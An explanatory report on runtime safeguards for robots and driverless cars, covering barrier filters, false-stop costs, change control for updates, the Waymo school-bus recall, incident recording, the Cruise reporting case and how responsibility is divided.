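Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Intervention-Robust VLA* and Agarwal's work all use a barrier filter as the safeguard for a robot arm with an obstacle in its way. The table compares these filters with the progress monitor.

| Safeguard and test | Result | Price | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues: real arm, obstacle stands still | Collisions in all 80 runs without the filter, none in 240 with it | Task success changed by between −40 and +5 points | – |
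| Agarwal: real arm, someone carries the obstacle | Contact in 11 of 16 runs without the filter, 3 of 16 with it | Completed tasks fell from 13 to 11 | 2.2 ms |
| Agarwal: simulation, obstacle still or moving | Arm disturbed the obstacle in 66% of runs without the filter, 27% with it | Completed tasks 63% and 61%, no clear difference | 2.2 ms |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues: simulation, 600 runs | Caught 19% of failures by the middle of the run, 64% by the end | False alarms in 5% of successful runs | 0.026 ms |

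The best result here is 240 hardware runs without a collision. By the rule of three, this is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 1.3 percent. The runs involved only one type of arm, two tasks and obstacles similar to those in the training data. The filter also prevented collisions with unfamiliar obstacles.

Moving obstacles are harder, but movement doesn't explain all of the difference. Agarwal's filter also failed in 27 percent of simulated runs where the obstacle stood still, partly because any shift of the obstacle by more than a millimetre counts as a failure. If only recorded contacts between robot and obstacle count, the filter reduces the rate across the still and moving conditions from 54 percent to 13 percent.

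Agarwal also measured how much a better view of the hazard would help. In the condition where the obstacle moved farthest, the arm disturbed it in 30 percent of runs when the filter kept using the obstacle's starting position. This fell to 22 percent when a camera tracked the obstacle, and to 18 percent when the filter had perfect knowledge of its shape and position. Most of the remaining failures therefore have other causes. The filter only approximates how the arm's joints will move, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. In six of the 624 runs with tracking, it protected the wrong object because the model that names the hazard had picked a plausible but incorrect one. The filter's records can't show this error as a violation, because the robot did keep its distance from the object the filter was guarding.

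The filter's corrections can also make the robot fail its task. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a model without the filter put a sponge into a basket in 30 percent of runs, hitting the obstacle every time. With the filter, it succeeded in 5 percent, because the filter had pushed the arm into positions that were not in the model's training data. When the researchers added demonstrations that went over the obstacle and past it on either side, the same model finished the task safely in 75 percent of runs.

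This training could not replace the filter. Without the filter, the retrained model still collided in 35 percent of runs with familiar obstacles and 65 percent of runs with unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore need both, and the training should prepare the model for the positions the filter will push it into.

Qin and colleagues tested a layer that checks rules and permissions, such as whether the robot may use a certain skill in a certain place. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96 percent of unauthorised actions. It was less effective once an action was under way. When conditions drifted out of bounds, the robot continued unsafely in 22 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent without the layer. Because these results come only from simulation, they show that the design can work but give little indication of how often it would fail on a real robot.

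### What a false stop costs

Each needless stop costs time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false stops a monitor can afford if every stop means resetting the task and starting again. In simplified form, the highest false-stop rate at which the monitor is still worth using is

f = p/(1 − p) × S/C

where p is the share of runs that would fail, S is what a stop saves in such a run, and C is what it costs in a run that would have succeeded.

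In the researchers' simulations, the answer was between 2.0 and 3.3 percent, even for an ideal monitor that spots every failure immediately. Monitors in this field commonly aim for 5 percent. Using one that the researchers tuned to that target took more time than using no monitor.

This result counts only lost time. Including injuries can greatly raise the acceptable rate of false stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot fails in 10 percent of runs, that stopping a failing run saves a quarter of the time a reset takes, and that a false stop wastes the time of 1.25 resets. The formula then gives an acceptable rate of 2.2 percent. Now suppose that one failure in 100 would injure someone, and that the operator considers an injury as bad as 1,000 resets. Each stop in a failing run then saves the equivalent of another 10 resets on average, and the acceptable rate rises to 91 percent.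 Many people would refuse to express an injury in resets, but an operator who sets the threshold by productivity alone gives injuries no weight at all.

False stops can also create danger indirectly. Workers who have to restart a robot many times a day will look for a way around the safeguard, and Uber's engineers in Tempe delayed emergency braking because they feared false alarms.

An alarm is more useful if the robot has a good response to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed runs from many intermediate points to see whether the robot could still have succeeded. For one model, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which carrying on would probably have worked. With a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, lets go of the object and pulls back, the number rose to 34. In other tests, the same script made success less likely. A team choosing a monitor should therefore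 test it together with the response it triggers.

### Harms that a distance check misses

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036, where a resident asks a humanoid to run a "nice and toasty" bath and another robot hands a cup of coffee to someone frail. A barrier filter would make sure the arm approaches slowly and doesn't bump into the person. But it would still let the robot hand over coffee hot enough to scald, because the filter has no variable for temperature.

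Such harms often happen after the robot has finished moving, so stopping quickly doesn't help. The table gives some invented cases.

| Harm | Why the distance check passes it | What could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalding coffee | The handover is slow and gentle | A temperature sensor in the gripper, with a limit set by care staff |
| Bath water that is too hot | Nobody is near the arm when it turns the tap | A valve that limits the water temperature |
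| The right pills for the wrong resident | The robot keeps its distance | A scan of the label and the resident's wristband |
| A box that sticks out over the edge of a shelf | The aisle is empty when the robot lets go | A check of the box's position before the robot leaves |

Barrier filters can enforce some rules of this kind once someone has expressed the rules in numbers. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions earlier work that uses these filters for semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is. For instance, a rule against carrying a full cup above a laptop becomes a forbidden region over the laptop. Thinking of the rules is the difficult part, and a general-purpose robot needs a great many of them.

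A language model can cover more cases by checking the robot's plan before the robot starts. Qin and colleagues cite RoboGuard, which checks plans this way and reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. But the checker has only the information in the plan, so it could miss the danger in "Bring Mrs Jones her coffee" if the coffee is very hot and Mrs Jones's hands shake.

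Removing the hazard from the robot's control is better where possible. The valve in the bathroom works even if the robot misunderstands "toasty", its sensors fail and its monitor raises no alarm. It also protects residents who run the bath themselves.

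## When is an update safe to release?

Engineers test a runtime safeguard on a particular version of a machine, and an update can change the machine enough that the safeguard may no longer protect people from it. For example, retraining a robot's model changes the activations that Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress monitor reads, so the developer has to refit the monitor and measure its detection rate again, even though the monitor's own code hasn't changed.

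### How a change makes old evidence invalid

The warehouse robot, travelling at 0.9 metres per second, needs 94 centimetres to stop for someone walking towards it. Its protective field is 100 centimetres long, which leaves a margin of 6 centimetres. Any of the changes below would make that margin unreliable.

*Illustrative changes with invented figures*

| Change | What is different | Effect on the stopping claim |
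| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | The robot now prefers a shortcut past the canteen, where people sometimes run | Someone running at 3 m/s covers 120 cm while the robot stops |
| New sensor | The scanner needs 0.15 s to detect a person instead of 0.05 s | The robot needs 119 cm |
| New tool | A lifting fork sticks out 10 cm beyond the old front edge | Only 90 cm of the field is left |
| New site | The floor's friction is 0.45 instead of 0.6 | The robot needs 104 cm, unless its grip check slows it first |

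The robot would stop too late if nobody extended the protective field, even if the new scanner had a longer range and a better test score than the old one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also lists less obvious changes, such as recalibrating a sensor, moving to another cloud service or giving a new group of users permission to command the robot. It includes incidents and newly discovered hazards too, which can show that an old safety claim was wrong even when the machine hasn't changed.

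An integrator therefore needs to know which version of the machine each piece of evidence describes. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving interface contracts version numbers and revising them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

### Why a small change to a learned model can spread

In conventional software, an engineer can often find out which other functions use the one they are changing. A trained model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights and uses the same weights in many situations. Training that corrects the model's behaviour in one situation can therefore change its behaviour in another.

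A very simple model might decide whether the warehouse robot should slow down early for something that may move into its path. It adds 0.3 if the thing is upright, 0.4 if it is reflective and 0.4 if it is moving, and the robot slows down if the total is at least 0.65. Pallets wrapped in shiny film score 0.7, so the robot keeps slowing down for them. The developer retrains the model on pictures of wrapped pallets until their score falls to 0.5. Because the pallets are upright and reflective, training lowers the weights for those two features by 0.1 each.

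| What the robot sees | Old score | New score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapped pallet | 0.7 | 0.5 | The robot no longer slows down, as intended |
| Walking worker in a reflective vest | 1.1 | 0.9 | The robot still slows down |
| Walking worker without a vest | 0.7 | 0.6 | The robot no longer slows down |

The training pictures contained no people, and a test with workers in vests would find nothing wrong. Real models have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can identify the side effects by inspecting them. Developers usually mix old training examples with the new ones to limit these effects, but this mainly protects the model's behavior in situations the old examples cover.

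### Change control, step by step

Change control is the process of deciding which tests and approvals a modification needs before release. Suppose the developer wants to release the model that no longer slows down for pallets, but hasn't yet noticed how it behaves near workers.

The developer first classifies the change by what the machine could do differently. The number of altered lines of code is a poor guide, because changing a single number can raise a robot's top speed, while redesigning a status screen may take thousands of lines without affecting movement. The retrained model affects how the robot behaves near people, so it belongs in the strictest class.

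Next, the developer follows the links in the assumption register to the claims the change affects. The claim that the robot stops within its protective field depends on the scanner and brakes, which have not changed. But the claim that it slows down early for people depends on tests of the old model, so it is no longer supported.

The developer then reruns the tests behind that claim. This is regression testing, which checks that a new version still does what the old one did correctly. The tests should include every earlier failure, so that an old fault can't return unnoticed. However, they won't reveal the new fault if they include only people wearing vests.

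A developer can find cases that nobody wrote a test for by feeding the same camera recordings to the old and new versions and looking at every case where they disagree.

*Illustrative comparison on 10,000 recorded encounters*

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 9,780 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 150 | 40 |

The new version makes 70 mistakes instead of 190, so its average score is much better. But 30 of the 70 are mistakes the old version didn't make, and the developer should look at those first. If they are all needless stops, the update is probably an improvement, but if they are all missed workers without vests, the developer should not release it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against releasing an update merely because it does better on average.

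A comparison based on recordings is limited because the recorded people can't react to the new model. If the new model would have driven on where the old one slowed down, the developer can't tell from the recording whether the worker would have stepped back. A simulator can supply the reaction, but the result then also depends on the simulator's assumptions about people.

After these tests, the developer releases the update in stages, starting with a few robots. Suppose the update has a fault that appears on average once in 500 days of robot operation. Ten robots running for a week have a 13 percent chance of showing it at least once, while a hundred robots running for two weeks have a 94 percent chance. A first week without faults on a few robots is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe, and weaker still if those robots work where everyone wears a vest.

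The developer should choose the indicators and their thresholds before the first stage begins. For this robot, one indicator could be how often a person enters the protective field while the robot is moving at full speed. If that rate crosses its threshold, a named person halts the release.

The developer also needs a working way to return to the old version, called a rollback. The old software may not run with a new scanner or read a new map, so somebody has to test the rollback too. Robots should switch versions only when they are parked and empty. If the old version has a dangerous fault of its own, rolling back would replace one danger with another, so the operator may have to restrict the robot's work until a better version is ready.

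### When local retesting is enough

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes. It says the whole system may need to be evaluated again when a change affects the robot's body, physical power or core behaviour, or the hazards people face.

A new scanner that meets the old one's contract should need only tests of the scanner and its connections. If it is slower than the contract allows, the integrator also has to recalculate the stopping distance and speed limits. Moving the robot from a warehouse to a hospital changes who is near it and how badly a collision could hurt them, so the integrator has to start over from the hazard analysis.

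Retrained models are the hardest to classify. A scanner's contract might contain a dozen measurable requirements, but nobody can write down everything that a vision-language-action model must keep doing. A developer who has no good evidence that the side effects of retraining are local should reopen every claim that depends on the model's behaviour. Another reason to have an independent safeguard is that claims resting on it can stay closed.

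Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company allows local retesting for any update that adds no more than 0.01 seconds to the robot's reaction time. An update that adds the full 0.01 seconds uses up 2.5 centimetres of the gap between the robot and a person walking towards it. If the robot starts with 6 centimetres to spare, the third such update makes it stop too late, even though each one passed its retest. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the limits in the original safety case as well as with the previous version.

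### The update behind the school-bus recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a side effect of this kind on real roads, caused by a software release in August 2025. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

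According to NHTSA, Waymo's software passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025. Those miles were all driven before the August release, so they could not reveal a fault it introduced. Koopman makes the general point in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new, safe miles on older software did not predict how the new software would respond to school buses.

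| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the fault |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on; Waymo later identifies this as the first known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
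| 5 to 17 November | The correction reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars are involved in two more incidents with Austin school buses |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo's known events began only after the broad release. Either the fault did not appear in the first few weeks, when fewer cars had the software, or nobody noticed it. Many schools are still on holiday or have only just reopened in late August, so the early cars may have encountered few school buses.

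### Reports from Atlanta and Austin

The first reports came from people outside the company. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). NHTSA's investigation followed a video of one case, in which a car drove around a bus while children were getting off.

The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to check the footage from its bus cameras. It found 20 violations since the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depends on somebody witnessing a violation. The two cities' totals are therefore weak evidence of where the cars behaved worse.

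In November, the Austin district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations and asked it to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. School Bus Fleet reports that five of them happened after Waymo sent the district a letter of reassurance on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had it yet.

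On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo refused to pause. The company believed its correction had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). But Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' violation rate was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Too little data has been published to check either comparison.

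The December recall changed nothing in the cars because they had all received the new software by 17 November. Waymo reported 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

A photograph in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026, School Transportation News) shows Waymo testing its software on school buses at the Austin district in December. Waymo described a joint effort to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, and it reported "material improvement" since its software update, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The violations continued. By mid-January the district had counted 24, and it asked Waymo again to stop driving at those times (Ekbatani, 2026).

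A few months later, Waymo responded differently to another fault, in which its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo changed its operations on 20 April 2026 as an interim remedy. When Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that May, NHTSA (2026) listed the final remedy as still under development. Waymo treated the closed construction zones in the same way. With the school buses, it relied on the software correction and kept driving during the hours when children were boarding.

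### What the recall query shows

NHTSA opened the query to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the remedy was complete. The query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

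Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not verify this (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny also points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The query can still lead to a demand for a new or wider recall.

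The correction could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the later period is much longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 10 incidents in the 8 school weeks before the correction and 15 in the 32 school weeks after it. Then 60 percent came afterwards, but the weekly rate fell from 1.25 to 0.47. The later count may also be higher because the fleet grew or because people watched Waymo's cars more closely after the news reports. To judge the correction, NHTSA needs to know how many times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period and how many of those encounters somebody checked.

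Waymo's reply has a similar gap, because nobody outside the company can turn the absence of citations since March into a violation rate without knowing how many school-bus encounters were observed. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars have thousands of these encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). If outsiders could confirm that 2,000 of the encounters since March were on camera and that all 2,000 were lawful, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 0.15 percent.

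The later incidents may also have had different causes. On 12 January, the car stopped and drove on only after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Correcting the car's judgement about blocking buses might not prevent this, even if the correction worked perfectly. But the event suggests that the software still had trouble recognising the signals a month after Waymo gathered data on light patterns in Austin.

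The violations probably had several causes from the start. Atlanta's reports go back to May, three months before the release that Waymo blames, and Waymo's report describes an analysis of "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that its cars had sometimes done so before. The fix could have removed the newest cause and left the older ones. That would explain how Waymo could validate the fix for the fault it had found while the violations continued.

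The case is strong evidence that an update can create dangerous behaviour in a system with a long record, and that correcting a known fault doesn't prove the larger safety claim. It doesn't yet show that this correction failed, because as of mid-November 2026 neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had published a conclusion about the cause of the later incidents. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the start of its investigation.

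Waymo owns its cars, so it could correct all of them within 12 days and knew which software each one had. A robot maker whose customers own the machines may have neither advantage. Some customers will postpone the update, and the maker may have to support several versions at once.

### Three legal approaches to updates

Waymo did not need the US government's approval before it released either update. American vehicle manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect appears later. UN vehicle rules, US medical-device law and EU product law each address some changes before a defect appears.

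| Approach | When the authority gets involved | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 156 | It certifies the manufacturer's update process and checks updates that affect approved systems | In force since January 2021 |
| US predetermined change control plans | It reviews a plan for future changes when it reviews the device | In US law since December 2022 |
| EU "substantial modification" | Large unplanned changes restart the assessment of the product | New rules for machinery apply from 20 January 2027 |

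UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to road vehicles in countries that have adopted it. The manufacturer must have a documented system for managing updates, which an approval authority certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record whether it affects any approved system and whether it changes anything else the vehicle needs for safe driving. If it affects an approved system in a way that matters for the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The European Union has required compliance for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States has not joined the agreement behind the regulation.

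The regulation also requires that a vehicle can return to its previous software, or at least enter a safe state, when an installation fails or is interrupted. Waymo's August release installed correctly, but the vehicles then drove badly. A manufacturer that only met this requirement would have no plan for such a release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The underlying law is binding, and the FDA supplements it with non-binding guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

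For example, the maker of a surgical robot could plan to retrain the robot's image recognition on pictures from new hospitals, and commit to releasing the new model only if it misses no more blood vessels than the old one on a fixed set of test images. The maker must therefore set the pass mark before it has a new model to sell. But a fixed set of images can miss side effects, just as the tests with reflective vests did, so the FDA has to judge how widely the plan tests for them. The law covers only medical devices, so the warehouse robot's maker can copy the method but gains no legal permission from it.

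Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older machinery directive on 20 January 2027, a physical or digital change to a machine is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions: the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain further protection necessary. That protection can be a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it.

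Suppose the warehouse operator raises the robot's speed to 2.5 metres per second and has to add a longer-range scanner and reprogram the safety system. If the manufacturer had not planned for this, the operator would probably become the manufacturer legally and have to assess the robot again. The retrained model that overlooks workers without vests is harder to classify. It increases a risk, but the change may fall outside the definition if more training can fix the problem without altering the safety control system. The manufacturer would still be responsible for its product, but this rule would not require a new assessment.

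Under the EU's AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The system then needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial, which is close to the FDA's approach. Because the definition depends on compliance as a whole, it could cover a retrained model that needs no new guard. The Act mostly leaves road vehicles to their own approval rules. Its high-risk rules for AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, a company that updates such a product today does not yet have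 to follow them.

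## After a failure, how is the cause found and who answers for it?

When a warehouse robot hits somebody, the operator may suspect the latest update, the model developer may suspect the brakes, and the brake maker may suspect the floor. A record of the few seconds before the collision can settle much of this dispute if it contains the right data.

### What the record has to hold

Stanford Law School's list of records for investigating a failure covers the sensor state, the model and controller versions, the proposed action, the safety layer's decision, the command to the motors, any human intervention and the machine's response. An investigator also needs to know what the software concluded from its sensors and which version of the simulator was used for the tests.

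The table applies this list to an invented collision. The warehouse robot is driving at 0.9 metres per second when a worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. It brakes, but is still moving at 0.41 metres per second when it hits her. On a dry floor, it would have stopped 6 centimetres short of her.

*Illustrative record; times count from the moment the worker enters the protective field*

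| Item | Entry | What the investigator learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor state | 0.05 s: scanner reports a person; from 0.25 s: wheels locked | The scanner worked, and the wheels slid |
| Inferred state | Person approaching; floor friction 0.6, measured 40 minutes earlier | The robot relied on an old value |
| Proposed action | Continue at 0.9 m/s | The model did not react |
| Safeguard decision | 0.15 s: brake fully | The safeguard overruled the model |
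| Motor command | 0.18 s: full braking force | The decision reached the brakes on time |
| Human intervention | None | Nobody had overridden the robot |
| Movement | Slows at 2.9 m/s²; contact at 0.42 s | Braking was half as strong as it should have been |
| Versions | Model 14, controller 6, simulator 3 | Which tests and settings to look up |

All the times have to come from one clock. If the brake computer's clock ran 0.2 seconds ahead of the others, the command would appear to arrive at 0.38 seconds, and the investigator would blame a slow network.

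A robot can't store all its data indefinitely, so it usually overwrites recent data unless something triggers the recorder to save them. If the trigger is badly chosen, the robot may overwrite its record of a failure. Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that the crash recorders in ordinary cars typically save data only if the impact is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

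The length of the saved period matters too. Under a May 2026 proposal for the UN's automated-driving rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, vehicles would save camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. That would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact, but not the last warning to the BlueCruise driver in San Antonio, 8 seconds before his crash.

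The more harm a machine could do to people, the more detailed its records should be. Liu and Liu (2026) argue for records in proportion to risk in their framework for clinical robots, though nobody has tested the framework yet. By that reasoning, a robot that lifts patients needs a fuller record than one that mops the corridor.

### From the movement back to the simulator

With the full record, the investigator can work backwards through the collision:

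1. The robot slowed at 2.9 m/s², but the stopping claim depends on 5.9.
2. The brakes received the full command on time, which clears the scanner, the computer and the network. That leaves the brakes and the floor.
3. The wheels had locked and were sliding, so the brakes worked and the floor was slippery.
4. The robot would have slowed to 0.6 metres per second if it had known this, and at that speed it would have stopped in time. But it was still using a friction value from 40 minutes earlier, before somebody spilled water in the aisle.
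5. The check in the assumption register measures grip only during braking, so until the robot brakes again it assumes that the floor hasn't changed.
6. In version 3 of the simulator, friction stayed the same from the start of each run to the end. A value measured once was always right, and no simulated test could expose the assumption.

A missing entry can end the search early. Without the wheel data, the investigator would be stuck at step 2, and the puddle would probably dry before anyone thought to look for it. The operator might replace working brakes and send the robot back to work. Without the simulator version, the investigator would find the outdated friction value but not why the tests missed it, and other robots tested in the same simulator would keep the fault.

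Finding the cause is harder when the fault lies inside a learned model, because no line of code corresponds to the mistake. The investigator can instead feed the recorded images to the same version of the model and change one thing at a time, such as the worker's vest or the lighting. This works only if the developer has kept a working copy of that version.

### Why near misses matter

If the worker had walked a little more slowly, the robot would have stopped just short of her. The puddle, the old friction value and the flaw in the simulator would all still have been there, and the investigator could have found them without anybody getting hurt.

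Near misses are also more common than injuries. Suppose a fleet has one collision and 50 stops within 10 centimetres of a person each year. An operator who records those stops gets a warning about once a week, rather than waiting a year on average for the first collision.

These counts may rise because staff have become more willing to report, and may fall because managers blame whoever does. Operators also learn little from a near miss about accidents with different causes. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, asks that incident reports for automated vehicles include the distance driven, so that authorities can calculate an incident rate.

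GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a European proposal under which manufacturers would analyse every reported occurrence but could close a case without taking every corrective action they had identified. This is reasonable because some fixes would create larger risks than they remove. But a manufacturer that closes a case should record why, so that somebody can reopen it if the same thing happens again.

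### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light near Market and Fifth streets in San Francisco, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024). The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise's November 2023 recall notice, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

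Pulling over makes sense for a car stopped in a traffic lane, but this car did so based on a false inferred state. An investigator with only the motor commands would see a car leaving the road in an orderly way.

Cruise had a video that showed the dragging. The trouble lay in what it told NHTSA.

| Date | What Cruise gave NHTSA |
| --- | --- |
| 3 October, morning | A spoken summary that left out the dragging, and a video that failed to play at that point |
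| 3 October, afternoon | A written report that left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash |
| 3 October | A copy of the video, including the dragging |
| 10 days after the crash | A further report, which still did not mention it |

NHTSA therefore had the evidence within a day, but anyone who relied on the written reports would have learned only about the first impact. A recorder does not prevent a company from filing an incomplete report, so an investigator needs the original data as well as the company's account. The company should correct its report as soon as it knows something is missing.

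California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise admitted to filing a false record with the intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a three-year agreement, it also had to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year, or prosecutors could revive the charge. The U.S. Department of Justice gave Cruise credit in the settlement for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and for parting with the employees it held responsible.

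### Dividing the responsibility

Cruise ran its own cars, so NHTSA knew whom to ask. After the warehouse collision, an investigator may need evidence from five companies, some of which have no contract with each other. Stanford Law School recommends that such companies agree on their duties before deployment, including testing access, technical documentation, evidence retention, notice of updates, cooperation after incidents and the authority to suspend operation.

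*Illustrative division for the warehouse robot*

| Company | Evidence it keeps | Notice it owes the others | What it can suspend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World-model provider | Simulator versions, settings and known errors | An error in a version that developers have used | Use of that version |
| Model developer | Old models in working order, training data and test results | Every update, before release | A model version, in all robots that run it |
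| Integrator | Interface contracts, assumption register and approval records | A component that breaks its contract | Its approval of the installation |
| Hardware maker | Design data and test results for brakes and sensors | Defects and changes to parts | Sale and use of a faulty part |
| Operator | Event records, maintenance logs and site conditions | Accidents, near misses and changes to the site | The robot, immediately |

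Several parties contributed to the collision. The operator left water on the floor, the integrator accepted a grip check that worked only during braking, and the developer tested in a simulator where floors never changed. A contract can settle how they share the cost, but the injured worker should not have to sort that out first. Stanford Law School therefore wants the organisation that deploys the machine to be the one clear point of responsibility for the finished system. That organisation must judge whether the risk is acceptable, however complicated the supply chain is.

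This may be asking a lot of a small warehouse company. Although it can keep its floors clean, it can't examine a world model. It can refuse to buy a robot whose suppliers won't share their evidence, but only if a competing seller offers better terms.

Great Britain treats self-driving vehicles differently. Chen and Hynd explain that if the record shows the automated system was in control, the manufacturer or another authorised company is legally liable, not the person in the driver's seat. This places liability on the party that can change the software. A great deal of money can then depend on exactly when control passed between car and driver, which is a good reason to protect the record against tampering.

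Companies that lose money when a machine stops should not be the only ones with the authority to suspend it. After Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin, the company refused the school district's request to pause, and the district had no power to force it. In California, a public authority took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the crash. Consumer Reports wants US states and cities to keep such powers. In its December 2024 survey, 52 percent of American adults said their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how automated vehicles operate locally, and 21 percent said it should not.

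### Trade secrets

Companies have real secrets to protect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, argues that documents about suppliers, component specifications and the division of safety tasks would be valuable to competitors. It adds that a carmaker may know little about its suppliers' own suppliers, some of which are in countries where the regulator has no power.

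But secrecy can also hide patterns that would reveal a cause. In January 2026, Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a US House committee that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers conceal details of crashes on public roads. The draft would also require less crash reporting than NHTSA already requires. Meanwhile, NHTSA is renewing its reporting order with lighter requirements, which it says sharpen the focus on safety-critical information.

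Investigators can avoid much of this conflict by asking for specific evidence. None of the six steps in the warehouse case required the model's weights or training data. Where the model is in doubt, an independent laboratory could run a sealed copy on the recorded images and report only the results. AAMVA (2026), from the association of North American vehicle administrators, proposes a similar approach for safety cases, in which independent reviewers would examine the full document and the public would receive a summary without the confidential parts. It also calls for published figures on near misses and a shared international database of incidents.

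A new Product Liability Directive will make it harder for manufacturers to withhold evidence from injured people in the EU. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer disobeys, the court will presume that the product was defective, and the manufacturer will have to rebut that presumption.

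### The UN rules on automated driving

For vehicles, the UN rules of June 2026 would turn many of these duties into law. They apply to systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over, but not to driver assistance such as BlueCruise. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Besides making their test environments credible, manufacturers have four main duties:

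- They run a safety management system, a set of processes for handling risk from development to the end of the vehicle's use, and outsiders audit it.
- They write a safety case, which the authority or an assessor reviews.
- They monitor the vehicles in service. They notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones soon afterwards and describe wider trends at regular intervals.
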